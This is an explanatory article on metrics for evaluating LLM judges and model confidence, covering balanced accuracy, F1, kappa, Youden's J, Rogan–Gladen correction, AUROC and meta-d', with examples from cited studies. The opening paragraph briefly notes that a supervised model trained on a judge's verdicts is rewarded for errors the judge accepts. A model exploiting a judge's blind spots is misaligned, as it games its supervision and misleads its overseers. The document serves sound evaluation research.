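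Answers from other models are the natural pool for testing claims about supervision, where one model checks another's work. They are also good for ranking judges, because every judge can assess the same answers. The models that write the answers need to be about as capable as the models that the judge will supervise. Someone who tested Qwen2.5-72B on Llama-3.1-8B's errors would expect it to catch two thirds of mistakes, and would badly misjudge its value as a supervisor of Qwen3-32B. Even a well-matched pool can become outdated if the supervised model trains on the judge's verdicts, because that training rewards any errors the judge accepts.

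Constructed errors give the tester the most control. The tester knows exactly what is wrong, can keep everything else the same and can vary one feature at a time, as Davidson and colleagues did with their chart songs. The meaning of a score depends on how the errors were constructed. Swapped answers and scaled numbers are easy to reject, while the false summaries written by GPT-4 were very hard. If people write the correct answers and a model writes the wrong ones, style can reveal which answer is correct or mislead the judge. Taking both from the same writer reduces that problem.

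Easy constructed errors are most informative when a judge fails on them, because a judge that accepts a painter's name when the question asks for a city is unlikely to catch a more plausible mistake. Success on them is evidence only that the judge can reject errors of that kind. Hard errors are most informative when a judge reliably rejects them without help from style or other clues, because it can then probably reject easier ones too. A judge that fails on hard errors may still be good enough to filter the mistakes that a particular model actually makes.

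## Balanced accuracy, F1 and chance-corrected agreement

To rank several judges on the same pool, a tester needs to combine each judge's two rates, *a* and *f*, into one number. Accuracy weights *a* and 1 − *f* by the base rate, while balanced accuracy, (*a* + 1 − *f*)/2, weights them equally. The imaginary judge's balanced accuracy is therefore 0.75 at every base rate, provided the wrong answers stay equally hard to spot. Youden's *J*, which is *a* − *f*, is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The imaginary judge scores 0.5 on this scale. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls balanced accuracy "macro recall" and describes it as accuracy recalculated for a pool with equal shares of each class.

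Researchers also use F1 and Cohen's kappa when one kind of answer is much more common than the other. Both scores change with the base rate even if the judge stays the same.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, "correct" as positive | The same F1 for always accepting | F1, "wrong" as positive | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
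| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

### Why F1 and kappa move

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. If "correct" is the positive class, recall is the true positive rate and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In terms of the two rates,

F1 = 2*pa*/[*p* + *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The imaginary judge's recall is always 0.9, but its precision falls from 0.95 to 0.69 to 0.36 as correct answers become rarer, so its F1 falls too. At a base rate of 0.9, accepting every answer gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.9, and therefore a higher F1 than the judge's.

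The F1 formula does not include correct rejections. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of a classifier that gets 90 of 100 positive cases right and makes 10 false positives. Its F1 is 0.90 whether it correctly rejects no negative cases or 10,000. A judge with these results would accept every wrong answer in the first case and reject 99.9% of them in the second.

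F1 ignores correct verdicts on the negative class, so the score depends on which class is treated as positive. At a base rate of 0.9, making "wrong" the positive class lowers the imaginary judge's F1 from 0.93 to 0.48 for the same verdicts, and lowers the score for always accepting from 0.95 to 0. An F1 score is therefore uninterpretable unless the researchers say which class they treated as positive. Macro-F1, the average of the two versions, avoids that choice but still depends on the base rate. For this judge it is 0.70 at a base rate of 0.9, and 0.74 and 0.63 at the other two base rates.

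Kappa corrects accuracy for guessing with a chance level of *c* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of answers that the judge accepts. At a base rate of 0.9, the imaginary judge accepts 85% of the answers, so *c* is 0.78. Its accuracy of 0.87 covers 0.09 of the remaining 0.22, for a kappa of 0.41. A little algebra shows where *J* comes in:

accuracy − *c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*J*

A judge with a *J* of zero therefore has a kappa of zero on every pool that contains both correct and incorrect answers, which is an advantage over F1. At a base rate of one half, kappa equals *J*. But for a judge that makes both kinds of error, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes kappa approach zero as either kind of answer becomes rare.

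A low kappa can reflect a worse judge even when the totals are skewed. Baygin and colleagues compare two tables of 100 cases with the same accuracy, 0.85, but kappas of 0.70 and 0.32. They attribute the lower kappa to the skewed totals and say it does not indicate worse raters. But if one of the two raters is the truth, their counts suggest that the second judge is much worse on the rare negative cases. The first judge accepts 87% of positive cases and 17% of negative ones, while the second accepts 94% and 67%, so *J* falls from 0.70 to 0.27, slightly further than kappa.

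*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) shows that as one class becomes very rare, the share of it detected by the classifier with the best kappa or F1 can fall towards zero. If nearly all answers are correct, choosing a judge's threshold to maximise either score could therefore produce a judge that misses almost every error.

### Shrunken differences between models

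Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper written mostly at Meta, argue for *J* on the basis of what many judges are for. Developers often want to know how much more often one model succeeds, or breaks a rule, than another, and they use a judge to count. If a share *x* of a model's answers are correct, the judge accepts a share

*y* = *ax* + *f*(1 − *x*)

If a second model's share of correct answers is higher by Δ*x*, the share the judge accepts is higher by (*a* − *f*)Δ*x*, so the judge multiplies the true difference by *J*. The imaginary judge accepts 70% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and 75% from one that is right 70% of the time, so a 10-point lead appears as a 5-point lead.

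Their first example is detecting safety violations. Two judges assessed 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% were violations (the positive class).

| | First judge | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| *J* | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The second judge scores higher on accuracy and both forms of F1, while the first scores higher on *J* and balanced accuracy. A judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either. The first judge would also have higher accuracy than the second if more than about 27% of the responses were violations and both judges' rates stayed the same.

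Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%. They defined the best judge as the one that ranked the models most accurately, and tried to select it using each metric on a separate labelled set. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When it led to a different judge, the loss was also smaller than with accuracy. Averaged over all scenarios, judges selected by balanced accuracy ordered 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs of models correctly than the best judge did, compared with 6.7 for those selected by accuracy.

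These results support the derivation, but the test conditions favored it. The simulation drew each judge's two rates independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, and some of the lead may come from avoiding judges that nobody would consider. Each judge also had the same rates for all five models, as the derivation assumes. The data behind the two worked examples are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how typical those judges are.

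The derivation also leaves out noise, so *J* measures how much a judge understates a difference between models, but not how reliably it detects one. If a judge flags a share *s* of *n* responses, the standard deviation of that share is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is smaller for a judge that flags few. How well a judge ranks two similar models therefore depends on *J* divided by √(*s*(1 − *s*)). In the safety example this ratio is 1.55 for the first judge and 1.53 for the second, so they would be almost equally good at ranking models with violation rates near 8%. In the paper's other example, on response formats, balanced accuracy ranks a judge with a *J* of 0.225 above one with 0.20, but their ratios are 0.88 and 1.02, which reverses the order. On a single pool, ranking judges by this ratio is the same as ranking them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between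 verdicts and truth.

### Undoing the shrinkage

A tester who knows both rates can solve the equation for *x*:

*x* = (*y* − *f*)/(*a* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If the imaginary judge accepts 75% of a model's answers, the formula estimates that (0.75 − 0.40)/0.50, or 70%, are correct. Dividing by *J* also magnifies noise, so an error of 2 points in the measured share becomes 4 points when *J* is 0.5 and 20 points when *J* is 0.1.

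The larger danger is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen formula with one shared pair of rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When the rates were estimated separately for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. A different correction, which adjusts a small human-labelled sample from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

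The same equation can work well when the rates are stable. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how often models gave valid feedback on students' faulty Python programs. They fitted each judge's two rates to human labels for five models and assumed that the rates held for the others. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge without correction. The two studies suggest that a tester should measure *J* separately for each model, or at least for a sample of them, before applying the same correction to all.

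### When one error costs more than the other

When a judge filters answers instead of comparing models, accepting a faulty medical instruction may do great harm, while rejecting a good one may only mean asking the model again. Balanced accuracy ignores this difference. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call choosing a threshold by Youden's index "inconsistent with decision theory", because the index treats *a* and 1 − *f* as equally important.

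Suppose rejecting a correct answer costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs *w*. The expected cost per answer is then

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*fw*

A stricter judge, which accepts 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, has the same balanced accuracy as the imaginary judge, 0.75. The table compares them on 100 answers at a base rate of 0.6.

| Policy | Cost | Cheapest when |
| --- | --- | --- |
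| Accept everything | 40*w* | *w* is below 0.25 |
| Imaginary judge | 6 + 16*w* | *w* is between 0.25 and 1.5 |
| Stricter judge | 24 + 4*w* | *w* is between 1.5 and 9 |
| Reject everything | 60 | *w* is above 9 |

The two judges have the same total weighted error only at *w* = 1.5, which is *p*/(1 − *p*). Ranking judges by balanced accuracy is the same as ranking them by weighted error when each kind of error is weighted in inverse proportion to how common that kind of answer is. In the safety example of Collot and colleagues, that means treating a missed violation as 11 times as bad as a false alarm, while accuracy treats them as equally bad. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better filter if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which neither metric can determine.

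Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which here is *pa* − *w*(1 − *p*)*f*, the share of correct acceptances minus the weighted share of wrong ones. Net benefit and expected cost always add up to *p*, so they rank judges identically. Both depend on the base rate *p*, and the appropriate value is the one expected in use, which may differ from the one in the test pool.

Baygin and colleagues used simulated scores to show how much the choice of metric can matter. Of their 2,000 cases, 10% were positive, and missing a positive case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on separate data. The cost per 1,000 cases was 473.5 units with the threshold that maximised F1, 308 with the one that maximised *J*, and 279.5 with the one that minimised cost. *J* did fairly well because, at a base rate of 10%, it implies a cost ratio of 9, which is much closer to 20 than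 the ratio implied by accuracy.

### Leaning towards acceptance

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the judge's threshold. For a judge with a sensitivity (*d'*) of 1, moving the threshold one standard deviation from the midpoint towards acceptance lowers balanced accuracy.

| | Unbiased threshold | One unit more lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 0.69 | 0.93 |
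| False positive rate | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| F1 on an equal mix | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy at a base rate of 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The judge tells correct from wrong answers equally well in both columns, but its *J* falls from 0.38 to 0.24. A tester who read *J* as a measure of ability would conclude that the judge had lost more than a third of its ability. F1 and accuracy rise because leniency increases both here. This kind of acceptance bias can also distort the gap between judging and answering, since a model may have the information it needs to judge an answer but still score badly because of a poor threshold.

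Jain and colleagues found that most of their 14 judges leaned towards accepting feedback. Typically, a judge accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of 0.91 but a balanced accuracy of 0.61. The strictest judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 84% of the valid feedback and rejected 54% of the invalid feedback, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

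Despite this apparent improvement, Gemini may have been no better at telling good feedback from bad, only less inclined to approve it. Under the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, a judge at the two limits has a *d'* of 1.08, and Gemini's is 1.07. If so, the remedy for the lenient judges might be a different threshold rather than a better model. One of the paper's methods makes approval harder by rejecting feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. It rejected 31% of invalid feedback, up from 19% under majority voting, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

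Judges can also lean towards rejecting answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the judges could always see a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, longer accounts led the judges to reject more correct recommendations, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed ones. They caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations throughout. Two Claude Opus models changed little, but Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%.

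Overall accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, and balanced accuracy fell by the same amount because the pool was an equal mix of correct and incorrect work, but the estimated *d'* rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The researchers attribute the whole drop to the threshold. That is probably right, although *d'* is hard to estimate when a judge catches nearly every error, because the result then depends on how the researchers adjust rates close to 100%. They also calculated that, per 1,000 recommendations, detailed accounts prevented 7 missed errors and caused 105 extra rejections of correct work, so they would be worth including only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

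Changing a model's settings can affect its sensitivity as well as its threshold. Both moved when Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. A tester therefore has to estimate *d'* as well as *J*, or collect graded scores, before attributing a low balanced accuracy to bias.

Equal weighting can extend beyond correct and incorrect answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's explanations help a reader tell if its answers are right. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then average the raters' accuracy with the explanation over the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% on plain accuracy but 50% on this measure.

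### Too few wrong answers

Equal weighting makes balanced accuracy sensitive to a few verdicts when one class is small. In a pool of 200 answers with only 10 wrong ones, changing the verdict on one wrong answer moves balanced accuracy by 5 points, 19 times as much as changing the verdict on one correct answer.

The imaginary judge's false positive rate of 0.4 is estimated from ten wrong answers, so its standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is about 0.15. The true positive rate is estimated from 190 correct answers and has a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error of balanced accuracy is therefore 0.08, compared with 0.02 for plain accuracy on the same 200 answers. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, it would be 0.03.

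For small samples, Baygin and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1. If the judge accepts 4 of the 10 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.17 to 0.69. Even if the tester knew the true positive rate exactly, balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.87. Two judges whose balanced accuracies differ by 5 points on a pool with so few wrong answers could easily rank in the opposite order on another pool.

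In the simulations of Collot and colleagues, balanced accuracy still led to the smallest loss in ranking when positive cases made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set. But their judges' rates were spread from 0 to 1, so large differences between judges were common, and the default labelled set in these tests had 2,000 cases. Telling two good judges apart takes more data. To reduce the standard error of a false positive rate near 0.4 to 0.05, a tester needs 96 wrong answers, which means labelling about 1,900 answers if only 5% are wrong.

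## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

A poor threshold lowers a judge's balanced accuracy even if the judge ranks answers well. If the judge gives each answer a score, such as a stated confidence or the probability of the word "Yes", the tester can examine every threshold instead of one. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

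Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to three correct answers and 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20 to three wrong ones.

| Lowest score accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
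| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The curve moves up by a third each time the threshold passes a correct answer, and to the right by a third each time it passes a wrong one. Each wrong answer therefore adds a column to the area under the curve, one third wide and as high as the share of correct answers that score above it. The three columns have heights of 1/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 7/9, or about 0.78.

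Counting pairs gives the same result. The correct answer has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. AUROC is thus the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is also the judge's accuracy in a two-way choice between such answers if it picks the one with the higher score.

Balanced accuracy in this example ranges from 0.50 to 0.83, while AUROC has a single value. Including every wrong answer ten times would lower the base rate from 50% to 9% but leave AUROC at 0.78, because the correct answers would still score higher in the same share of pairs. Squaring all the scores would not change AUROC either, since their order would stay the same. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. The confidence that models state in words often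 has a distorted scale, but it can still rank answers well.

A user who has to pick a threshold needs more than the ranking. If the judge accepts scores of 0.60 and above, 3 of the 4 accepted answers are correct in the original pool, but only 3 of 13 are correct in the pool with ten copies of each wrong answer. For such uneven pools, *ChainUQ* (2026) adds the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the base rate. Random scores get an area roughly equal to the base rate, so results from pools with different base rates aren't comparable.

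### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

If the judge only says yes or no, its scores are in effect 1 and 0. A correct answer outscores a wrong one when the judge accepts the first and rejects the second, and the two tie when it gives both the same verdict. Therefore

AUROC = *a*(1 − *f*) + ½[*af* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)] = (*a* + 1 − *f*)/2,

which is balanced accuracy. The imaginary judge, with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, has an AUROC of 0.75 on its verdicts. Under the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, its AUROC would be 0.86 if the tester could see the evidence behind them. An AUROC from hard verdicts is therefore not comparable with one from probabilities.

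Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same sensitivity, with *d'* values of 0.94 and 0.95 respectively. The published percentages imply that GPT 5.2 said yes on 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with 84% and 53% for Claude. An AUROC computed from these yes-or-no replies would be 0.59 for GPT 5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. If confidence follows the bell curves that *d'* assumes, graded scores would give about 0.75 for both.

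For some smaller open models, the researchers also used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.60 on these probabilities, while its yes-or-no replies imply only 0.54.

Subtracting generation accuracy from AUROC is no better, because guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC and close to 0 on generation accuracy. Rescaling AUROC to 2 × AUROC − 1 gives guessing a score of 0, but choosing between two answers is still much easier than writing one.

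### A score that reflects only the question

In most of the pairs that AUROC compares, the two answers are to different questions. A judge can therefore score well by recognising which questions are easy, even if it cannot tell a right answer to a given question from a wrong one.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. The judge scores every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard question 0. If we draw a random correct answer and a random wrong one, each can come from an easy or a hard question, so there are four possibilities.

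| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | Hard question | 0.81 | Correct answer wins |
| Easy question | Easy question | 0.09 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 0.09 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 0.01 | Wrong answer wins |

The AUROC is 0.81 plus half of 0.18, or 0.90. But all answers to the same question have the same score, so the scores can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones within a question, and the AUROC within each question is 0.50. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in an example with two questions.

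The pooled AUROC depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. A score that reflects only each question's success rate would get 0.50 if all the questions were equally difficult, 0.70 if the success rates were 70% and 30%, and 0.83 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Such a score can still help a user decide which questions to accept answers to. If the user accepted answers only to easy questions, 90% of the accepted answers would be correct instead of 50%, but half of the questions would be left unanswered. The score is useless for picking the best of several answers to one question.

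A tester can measure that ability with within-question AUROC, by calculating AUROC separately for each question that has both correct and wrong answers, then averaging the results. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar measure for comparing several answers to the same question by confidence. It counts every pair of one right and one wrong answer equally, which gives more weight to questions with a balanced mix of answers. A question with five right and five wrong answers has 25 pairs, while one with nine right and one wrong has nine.

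If λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, and each pair counts equally,

pooled AUROC = λ × (same-question AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (different-question AUROC)

With 50 easy and 50 hard questions and ten answers to each, λ is 0.36%. Even if the judge ranked every same-question pair correctly and nothing else changed, pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.900 to 0.902. With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pool contains no information about the judge's ability to choose between answers to the same question.

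### Studies that report both

Zhou and colleagues calculated both figures for five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They derived their scores from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as it writes. One score, the "logit gap", is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole response.

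On average, the logit gap ranked the correct answer higher in 58% of same-question pairs and 80% of different-question pairs. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was also 0.80. The researchers compared 60 combinations of model, dataset and type of score, and in all of them the correct answer ranked higher more often in different-question pairs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of the 60.

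Some of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always or never solves, which can't contribute to a within-question figure. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a related measure, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. It was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on those with both correct and wrong answers. Within-question AUROC, with every question weighted equally, was 0.615, and the interval for the remaining difference included zero. The result also varied by model, from 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B.

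Scores from the opening tokens of a response already ranked questions by difficulty but were close to chance at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Scores from the final answer's tokens were best at separating them, but their AUROC averaged only 0.633. These scores measure how certain a model is of its wording, so a judge that reads an answer and checks it might do considerably better.

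Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how high the AUROC can get from problem difficulty alone, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution or the problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that other researchers had reported for probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict success from a model's internal activations.

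Most problems in this dataset had only two attempts. When one is right and the other wrong, Bulut's score gives the right attempt a 0 because the other attempt failed, and the wrong attempt a 1 because the other succeeded. It therefore ranks every such pair backwards. Its pooled AUROC is 0.873, but its within-question AUROC is 0.

Bulut also reconstructed one of the published probes, which predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data were 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, generated by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On a sample of eight solutions per problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On all the solutions to the 22 problems with enough failures to analyse, the within-question AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-question AUROC was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

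That probe had learned from pooled data, so it might have missed information in the activations. Bulut trained another after subtracting each problem's average activations, which removes most of what the probe could learn about difficulty. The new probe reached 0.556 after 32 tokens and slightly less later. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The analysis covers one small model, one subject and the early part of each solution, so it doesn't rule out better predictions from a finished answer.

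A tester with only one answer per question can check whether a judge's score adds anything to a prediction made from the question alone. In Bulut's test on two other small models, a prediction based on the model's identity and the problem's text, topic and difficulty rating had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, but the interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test could not rule out a moderate benefit.

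The trivia experiment by Park and colleagues has the same limitation by design. They asked each model whether it knew the answer to a question, without showing it the answer it had given. This score is the same for every answer to a question, so its within-question AUROC is 0.50 however well it predicts which questions the model can answer.

### What a model can know about its own answers

When a model rates its own answers, AUROC also depends on how well the model does the task. Suppose it has to classify a sentence as positive or negative from noisy evidence. It answers according to which side of the midpoint the evidence falls on, and bases its confidence on the distance from the midpoint. It is wrong when noise carries the evidence to the wrong side, and it has no other information that could reveal the error. If *d'* is high, noise rarely carries the evidence far past the midpoint, so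 wrong answers usually come with low confidence. If *d'* is low, right and wrong answers both tend to lie near the midpoint, so confidence doesn't separate them well.

The table gives the AUROC of an unbiased model that uses all of its evidence, assuming the equal-width bell curves. *d'* measures how well the model separates positive from negative sentences.

| *d'* on the task | Share of answers correct | AUROC of its confidence |
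| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore as good as possible for a model with a *d'* of 2, but a model with a *d'* of 3 and the same AUROC would be wasting some of its evidence. Psychologists call the first decision type 1 and the confidence rating type 2, and they use a measure called meta-*d'* to account for AUROC's dependence on *d'*. Meta-*d'* is the *d'* an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d'* gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. A model with a *d'* of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 would have a meta-*d'* of about 2 and an M-ratio of about 0.67.

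Servajean and Servajean argue that AUROC alone cannot show whether one model assesses itself better than another, because the difference may come from the task. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way tasks: telling positive from negative sentences, telling spoken from written ones, and detecting whether the word "the" had been deleted. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did at least 10,000 trials of each task.

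All the M-ratios were below 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations, AUROC and *d'* had a rank correlation of 0.9. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, but their AUROCs did. A tester who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that these models assessed themselves better on some tasks than on others, even though they used a similar share of their evidence on every task.

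Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek had on positive and negative ones. The researchers chose this comparison, which changes both the model and the task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed, even where GPT-5's *d'* was more than twice as high as the others'. The case for correcting AUROC is therefore strongest when the tasks differ.

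Meta-*d'* is harder to apply to free-form answers because the theory behind it assumes a choice between two responses. A tester can relabel written answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and run the same calculation, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may violate the theory's assumptions, and some researchers avoid it for that reason. The M-ratio can also exceed its usual maximum of 1 when a model works through a problem again before rating its answer, because the model may obtain new evidence. Recent work in psychology has found that the M-ratio is not fully independent of task ability or confidence bias. Where meta-*d'* does not apply, Servajean and Servajean recommend caution in comparing AUROCs between conditions with different task performance.

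A model's self-assessment can clearly improve without the model getting better at the task. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to report more accurately whether it knew the answers to trivia questions. The *d'* of its reports rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while the share of questions it answered correctly fell by one percentage point.

For someone deciding when to trust a model, the uncorrected AUROC may be the more useful figure, since it doesn't matter to the user why confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of a person who follows a model's advice only when its confidence indicates that it is more likely to be right than they are. If the person is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 76% with a model that is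 75% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.60, but 81% with a model that is only 70% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.85. In an experiment with 110 people who had to find the most common colour among moving dots, advice with a higher AUROC also led to better decisions.

### When a model makes almost no mistakes

AUROC requires both correct and wrong answers, and strong models may give very few wrong ones. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked five OpenAI models to decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems related to depression. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The 108 trials with a right answer came from 36 case descriptions, each presented in three prompt formats.

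| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |

The error counts are calculated from the accuracies. For gpt-4.1-nano, the paper also gives an accuracy of 93.5%, or seven errors, with an AUROC of 0.876. Because gpt-4.1-mini made only four errors, each one determines a quarter of its AUROC, which could have fallen by up to 0.25 if the model had been more confident in one of them. The standard error of this AUROC would be roughly 0.1 even if the trials were independent, and three versions of the same case are not independent.

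Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models do not necessarily have more informative confidence, noting that gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC. That comparison depends on about ten wrong answers in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between gpt-5 and gpt-5-nano is more convincing because it is much larger and gpt-5-nano made 31 errors.

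The M-ratio needs even more data. Nazzal reports a tentative value of 0.31 for gpt-4.1-nano, from a meta-*d'* of 1.07 and a *d'* of 3.46. The model never mistook a depression case for Alzheimer's, so its *d'* depends on a standard adjustment that replaces a rate of zero with a small positive one. One such mistake would have lowered *d'* to about 3.0.

gpt-5.5's confidence varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence, so the lack of an AUROC does not mean that its confidence was uninformative. Nazzal recommends using harder cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses, which would produce more errors. But if a tester only adds very hard questions to an easy set, the pooled AUROC may rise just because the judge can tell hard questions from easy ones. Collecting several answers to each hard question would let the tester also calculate a within-question AUROC.

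### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows which answers are correct. For free-form answers, researchers often use automatic labels, some of which are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose 90% of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and 90% of those labelled wrong really are wrong. A true AUROC of 0.80 then becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.74. Every judge's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion, so the judges' ranking should not change.

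The more serious problem arises when the labels and the scores share a bias. Take 100 answers, half of them short and half long, with 25 correct in each half. A score that is simply higher for short answers has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the grader marks 10 of the correct long answers as incorrect, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60.

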